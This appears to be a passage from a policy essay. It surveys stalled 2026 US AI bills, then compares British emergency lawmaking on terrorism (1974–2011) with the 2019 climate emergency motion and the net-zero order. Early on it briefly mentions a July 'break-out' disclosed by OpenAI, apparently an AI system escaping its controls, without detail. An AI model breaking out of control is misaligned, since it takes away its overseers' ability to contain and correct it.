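Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on another AI bill with Amy Klobuchar but had not released it by mid-September. Hawley and Blumenthal were still promoting their 2025 bill to make the Energy Department test advanced systems. It would define an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control and major harm to civil liberties or labour markets, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. This was another bill in which senators who took loss of control seriously also covered present harms.

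Bills on present harms also mostly stalled, though a few got further. On 13 January the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them, but it was still not law in June, according to a tracker by Steptoe (2026). A bill against deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates had not moved beyond its introduction. Both had stalled before OpenAI disclosed the July break-out, so the summer's alarm cannot explain the delay up to then. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House did pass a bill on 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" post, that asks state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need.

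Bills to protect children who use AI were among those still in committee in December, according to Newsweek. The most recent federal law aimed directly at a present harm from AI was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Melania Trump had campaigned for it, and its passage did not depend on warnings about extinction.

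Moran joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, in forming a House caucus on AI safety. Whitesides complained that people in Washington too often presented the choice as doing nothing or banning AI. He used the idea of a ban to make his own "targeted solutions" look moderate. Sanders may have helped the audit bills by making them look moderate too, without winning votes for his own. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with Lieu in the House leadership, but Trump will still be able to veto what they pass.

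## Terrorism and climate change as emergencies in the UK Parliament

Senator Sanders's declaration of an emergency in 2026 had no legal force, and neither did the British House of Commons' declaration of a climate emergency on 1 May 2019. In November 1974, by contrast, Parliament responded to a terrorist bombing by giving the police new powers within days, and some of those powers are still law. Enough time has passed since both British cases to see what followed.

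### The Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974

In July 1974 an MP asked the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, to seek powers as strong as those of a 1939 Act against the Irish Republican Army, which used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Jenkins did not think additional powers would help (Hansard, 1974). On 21 November bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Four days later Jenkins announced a bill whose powers he called "Draconian" and, taken together, "unprecedented in peace time" (Hansard, 1974). He introduced it on 27 November, and it was law by the morning of 29 November.

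The Act banned the IRA and made it a crime to belong to it or give it money. The home secretary could expel terrorist suspects from Great Britain without a trial. Police could arrest people they reasonably suspected of terrorism without linking them to a particular crime, and hold them for 48 hours, or for seven days with the home secretary's approval. They could also question and search travellers to and from Ireland.

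Few cases fit the Copenhagen School's model so well. Jenkins named an enemy, asked Parliament to relax the normal rules and got its agreement within the week. Yet many MPs wanted to go further. Some shouted "Not enough" when he announced a maximum sentence of six months in the lower courts, and several wanted identity cards or the death penalty for terrorists. Jenkins thought identity cards would take a lot of work for little result, and he left the death penalty for a separate debate. In the main debate on the bill, also in Hansard, he defended the ban on the IRA by arguing that the public should no longer have to put up with demonstrations supporting it. He did not claim that the ban would by itself reduce the bombings.

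The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them, which made the bill easier to support. Sir Keith Joseph, speaking for the Conservatives, welcomed the clause as a "long-stop" (a cricket term for a backstop) in case MPs later found that they had made a mistake.

### Renewal as routine

The IRA had declared a ceasefire by the Act's first renewal in May 1975, but Parliament kept the Act because the threat of violence remained. That October Jenkins told MPs that the powers should continue under a new Act (Hansard, 1975). He later asked them to approve it "with regret" (Hansard, *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill*). Parliament passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The journalist Paul Anderson wrote in *Taking Liberties* that each one significantly strengthened the powers.

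Ní Cheallacháin's *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers* draws on a study of 85 Commons debates about counter-terrorism between 1973 and 2019. The main debate on the 1974 bill lasted six hours and included 42 speeches. Renewal debates averaged 13 speeches and lasted at most two hours. Of the 667 MPs who spoke in the 85 debates, about half spoke in only one, usually just after an attack, and about a fifth spoke in four or more.

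The MPs who did attend disagreed about what the Act was for, so they had no agreed way to tell whether it was working. Deaths in the conflict had fallen sharply by 1977. Supporters took this as proof that the powers worked, while opponents took it as proof that the country no longer needed them. Ministers also had a strong reason to be cautious. Tom King, a Conservative, said that criticism would be "ferocious" if a government seemed to have left people exposed to an unacceptable threat.

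Ní Cheallacháin argues that parliamentary oversight helped make the powers permanent. Most MPs accepted renewal and worked on improving reviews and appeals, which made the powers look less exceptional. In 1983 a review by Lord Jellicoe concluded that it made "little sense" to have special powers against terrorism from only one source. Limiting them to terrorism connected with Northern Ireland also made the law look anti-Irish. Jellicoe therefore recommended extending the powers to international terrorism, which removed the limit tying them to the original emergency.

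### The permanent law of 2000

The government proposed a permanent law as the conflict in Northern Ireland was ending with the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. Labour had spent more than a decade voting against renewal of the temporary law before it returned to power in 1997, but its home secretary, Jack Straw, introduced a Terrorism Bill in December 1999. Parliament took more than seven months to pass it, including seven days in Commons committee, according to the *Terrorism Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000).

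The Commons finished with the bill on 15 March 2000 and turned straight to renewing the old Act for the last time. Simon Hughes, a Liberal Democrat, asked about extra powers, never used, that Parliament had rushed through in 1998 after a bomb in Omagh killed 29 people. Straw answered that use was not the only evidence that a power was needed, since a power can also deter (Hansard, 2000). By that reasoning, a power could go unused indefinitely and still count as necessary. The exchange fills about five columns of Hansard, compared with about 119 for the main debate of 1974.

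Fisher, in *Terrorist threat construction and the transition to permanent British counterterrorism law*, explains the move to permanent law through language. Officials had begun to divide terrorism into Irish, domestic and international kinds, which let them negotiate with former enemies in Northern Ireland while describing terrorism in general as a growing evil that threatened democracy. Fisher's point about the labels is persuasive, because a temporary law against the IRA would have been hard to justify once the IRA's political allies were in talks.

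Her word counts are weaker evidence. She found 6,300 uses of "terror" in the parliamentary record of the 1990s and calculates an average of over 17 a day, but the correct average is fewer than two. She also acknowledges that frequency alone does not show influence. Part of the explanation is simply that Straw inherited the proposal for a permanent law, which an official inquiry by the judge Lord Lloyd had recommended in 1996, under the Conservatives.

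### Detention without trial and its replacements

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government asked Parliament to let the home secretary detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without charge if he could not deport them, for instance because they might face torture at home. This power was stronger than any in the 1974 Act, and Parliament agreed to it in about a month. To use it, Britain had to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows this only in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. No other European government did the same. By then almost everyone regarded Britain's use of detention without trial in Northern Ireland from 1971 as a failure, but *Terror, reason and rights* points out that this did not affect Parliament's decision.

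In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency but found that detaining only foreigners was discriminatory and went further than the emergency required, because British suspects could be just as dangerous and remained free. Lord Hoffmann alone denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation. The ruling could not repeal the law, but the detention power had an expiry date, and the government let it lapse in March 2005.

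| Law | Time in Parliament | Expiry clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 | Three days | Six months | Renewed or replaced until 2001 |
| Terrorism Act 2000 | More than seven months | None for its main powers | Still in force |
| Detention of foreign suspects, 2001 | One month | 15 months, then yearly | Lapsed in 2005 after the Law Lords' ruling |
| Control orders, 2005 | Under three weeks | Yearly | Renewed until 2011, then replaced |
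| Terrorism prevention and investigation measures, 2011 | Nearly seven months | Five years | Renewed in 2016 and 2021 |

Control orders allowed the home secretary to impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet, whether the suspect was British or foreign. The milder measures that replaced them in 2011 lasted at most two years, and ministers could no longer make a suspect move to another town. Parliament restored the power to relocate suspects in 2015 and raised the time limit to five years in 2021.

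MPs did not always give ministers the powers they asked for. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) examines the common charge that laws passed after attacks give governments whatever powers they want, and one of its cases is Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. Tony Blair's government wrote the bill after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, and wanted to let police hold suspects for 90 days without charge. The Commons refused and allowed 28 days, subject to yearly renewal. In January 2011 a new government let the 28-day period lapse, and the limit fell to 14.

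### Neal on security as ordinary politics

Andrew Neal, a professor of international security at the University of Edinburgh, has studied how this kind of lawmaking became normal parliamentary business. Unlike the Copenhagen School, he argued in *'Events Dear Boy, Events'* (2012) that security and ordinary politics are inseparable when considered in terms of what politicians have at stake. Politicians have to respond to a terrorist attack, take positions on it and avoid blame for it, much as they do with any other event that voters care about.

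Neal's *Security as Politics* (2019) follows British security politics from the early 1980s and uses interviews with parliamentarians and former security ministers. It argues that MPs used to think it common sense to leave security to the government but gradually became more involved (summarised in Sundaram 2021, *Review*). One of its examples is David Davis, a senior Conservative who resigned his seat in 2008 to protest against a counter-terrorism bill that he thought endangered civil liberties.

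Parliamentary committees also took up security much more often. In *Security as Normal Politics*, a chapter of the book, Neal describes their work as a different political game, in which members care less about beating the other party than about holding the government to account. One of several explanations he considers for the rise is that MPs became more active in general over the same period. If that is the main reason, the rise may have had little to do with security in particular.

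Neal's account and Ní Cheallacháin's description of poorly attended renewal debates could both be right, because the same MPs could neglect an annual vote and still question officials closely in committee. Debates on banning terrorist groups are similarly mixed. MPs usually approve the bans, but PRIO's *To ban or not to ban a terrorist organisation* argues that their questions force ministers to explain and justify each decision, so Parliament is less passive than it appears from the votes.

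It is harder to judge whether the routine is good. Ní Cheallacháin treats it as a warning, and Sundaram complains that Neal avoids taking a side. CoJiT's *The legislative response to terrorism* judges current British terrorism law satisfactory in most respects and generally compatible with human rights, but only after errors in Northern Ireland and since 2001. Two of the clearest corrections, the end of detention without trial and the return to a 14-day limit, came at least 30 years after the Birmingham bombings.

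### The climate motion of 1 May 2019

In April 2019 the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London and demanded that the government declare a climate emergency. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, put a motion to the Commons on 1 May to declare "an environment and climate emergency". The motion, recorded in Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), cited the UN climate panel's finding that keeping global warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030.

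Labour also asked the government to reach net zero, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits, before 2050 and to produce proposals on nature and waste within six months. MPs passed the motion without a vote. One MP then pointed out that it listed actions for the government to take, according to Parallel Parliament's *Environment and Climate Change Debate* (2019). But RNZ's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency* (2019) explained that the motion could not compel ministers to take any of them.

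Michael Gove, the environment secretary, agreed that there was an emergency but did not support Labour's demand to declare one. He recalled Britain's part in the world wars and urged the country to "lead now in defence of our planet", according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Bipartisan UK Parliament declares a climate emergency* (2019). The prime minister, Theresa May, chose not to order her MPs to vote against the motion and concentrated on the local elections, edie (2019) reported. The absence of opposition is therefore poor evidence that Conservative MPs accepted the emergency, because letting a non-binding motion through was politically easier than voting against it the day before an election.

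### Why the net-zero order followed

On 12 June the government proposed raising Britain's legal target for cutting emissions by 2050 from at least 80 per cent below 1990 levels to at least 100 per cent. Both Houses approved the order, and it took effect on 27 June, eight weeks after the emergency motion. The process that led to the order had begun the previous autumn, so the timing alone does not show that the emergency declaration caused the change.

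In October 2018, a week after the UN panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, their statutory adviser, whether Britain should tighten its emissions target. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to obtain the committee's advice before changing the target. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 in a report published on 2 May 2019, the day after the Commons debate, so it must have reached its conclusions before MPs voted. It estimated that meeting the target would cost 1 to 2 per cent of national income in 2050, the same range Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target.

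The date in the order also suggests the committee's influence. The government adopted the committee's target of net zero by 2050, whereas Labour's motion called for net zero *before* 2050 and Extinction Rebellion wanted it by 2025.

The advice therefore explains the content of the order and most of its timing. The motion may have helped a little by showing ministers that the order would pass easily. May had also announced her resignation on 24 May and had little time left to secure a legacy, which explains the haste at least as well. The protests could have influenced both the motion and the order, but ministers could not lawfully have made the order in June without the request of October 2018.

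### What councils did after declaring emergencies

Local councils began declaring climate emergencies in late 2018, and about three quarters had done so by 2021. Researchers have mostly studied what councils said they would do. IGov, an energy research group at the University of Exeter, examined 237 British councils that had made declarations and found that the declarations set earlier deadlines for cutting carbon, led to action plans, and called on the national government to do more.

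*What next for local government climate emergency declarations* reports interviews with experts and practitioners in London. Some councils had declared emergencies under pressure from residents or from above, and others had followed their neighbours. The interviewees saw the declarations as statements of intent, political gestures and a way to stimulate local action. The researchers argue that these purposes together made cutting emissions seem a local responsibility and left little room to ask whether councils were working at the right scale for the problem. Their argument is reasonable, since the Climate Change Committee estimated in 2020 that councils directly control only 2 to 5 per cent of the emissions in their areas.

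An environmental law charity looked for evidence that councils had followed through and concluded that in many instances "the action does not match the rhetoric", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*. It found that many councils had no clear path to their targets and no milestones, and it had trouble finding out what councils were doing. IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action* found that 30 per cent of the authorities it reviewed had published nothing about working with the public or with other agencies.

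The most favourable figures come from Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action*. Emissions per person fell by 9.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019 in areas aiming for net zero by 2030, and by 5.9 per cent in areas aiming for 2050. Carbon Copy admits that it cannot prove cause and effect. A causal link is unlikely, because most councils declared emergencies in 2019, when most of that fall had already happened. It is more likely that places already cutting emissions chose the earlier date.

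In the Australian state of Victoria, 39 of the 79 councils had declared a climate emergency by the end of 2022, and 34 of those 39 went on to write climate plans, according to Vote Earth Now's *Beyond the words*. But 38 of the 39 belonged to regional climate alliances, so they might have written plans anyway.

### Climate policy as risk management

Corry developed the idea of riskification largely to explain climate politics. He argued that climate change had never fully become a security issue, despite alarming speeches. British policy fits his argument well. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council in April 2007, members debated it but adopted nothing. The following year Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. It requires governments to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years ahead, and the Climate Change Committee to report on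 progress every year.

The 2019 motion left this system in place. Ministers met the demand for an emergency response with an order that changed a percentage in an existing statute. Methmann and Rothe had found the same pattern in global climate politics. The objection to calling this routine management, as Corry does, is that a net-zero economy requires far greater changes in daily life than most emergency powers do, though the order itself required none of them.

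### What separated the two emergencies

Terrorism and climate change differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered to Parliament's response. Comparing the terrorism laws with one another helps, as does looking at Covid-19, an emergency without an enemy that led Britain to impose severe restrictions.

The 1974 Act was easy to write because it had an identifiable enemy. Jenkins could list the IRA in a schedule, and a court could decide whether someone belonged to it. Nobody could write a similar list for the climate, since almost everyone who drives or heats a home contributes to the problem. But Parliament can grant emergency powers without an enemy. In March 2020 it passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week, and ministers ordered people to stay at home. Making peace with an enemy does not end the powers either, as the Terrorism Act 2000 shows.

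Speed depended more on having a suitable earlier law to use or copy. Jenkins borrowed the idea of expelling suspects from the 1939 Act, ministers imposed the lockdowns under a public health Act of 1984, and the net-zero order used a procedure from 2008. Police could use the 1974 powers on the day they took effect, whereas the net-zero order gave no official a new power and depended on decades of later decisions about cars, boilers and electricity.

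The terrorism laws burdened relatively few people. Fisher quotes the lawyers Conor Gearty and John Kimbell, who said that the powers had "alienated generations of Irish people". Detention without trial applied only to foreigners. When the government extended control orders to British citizens in 2005, the two Houses argued in a sitting of more than thirty hours before they agreed. The wider reach of the orders only partly explains this long dispute, because the Law Lords' ruling and a coming election also made MPs and peers more combative.

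Powers seem to last longest when most voters never feel their effects. Climate policy costs nearly everyone something. In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, citing the expense to families, though he kept the 2050 net-zero target. Two years later the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The Covid restrictions also affected almost everyone, and most had gone by the spring of 2022.

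Expiry clauses did not work as Joseph and others had hoped in 1974. They helped a severe bill to pass, and Parliament then renewed it for a quarter of a century. The clauses that did end a power did so with help from a court in 2005, a new government in 2011 and a tired public in 2022. Expiry clauses still gave opponents a fixed date by which ministers had to ask Parliament to renew a power. The main powers of the Terrorism Act 2000 have no such date, so opponents would need a majority to repeal them. The net-zero target has no expiry date either, which now helps to protect it, because it stays in force until a government acts to change it.
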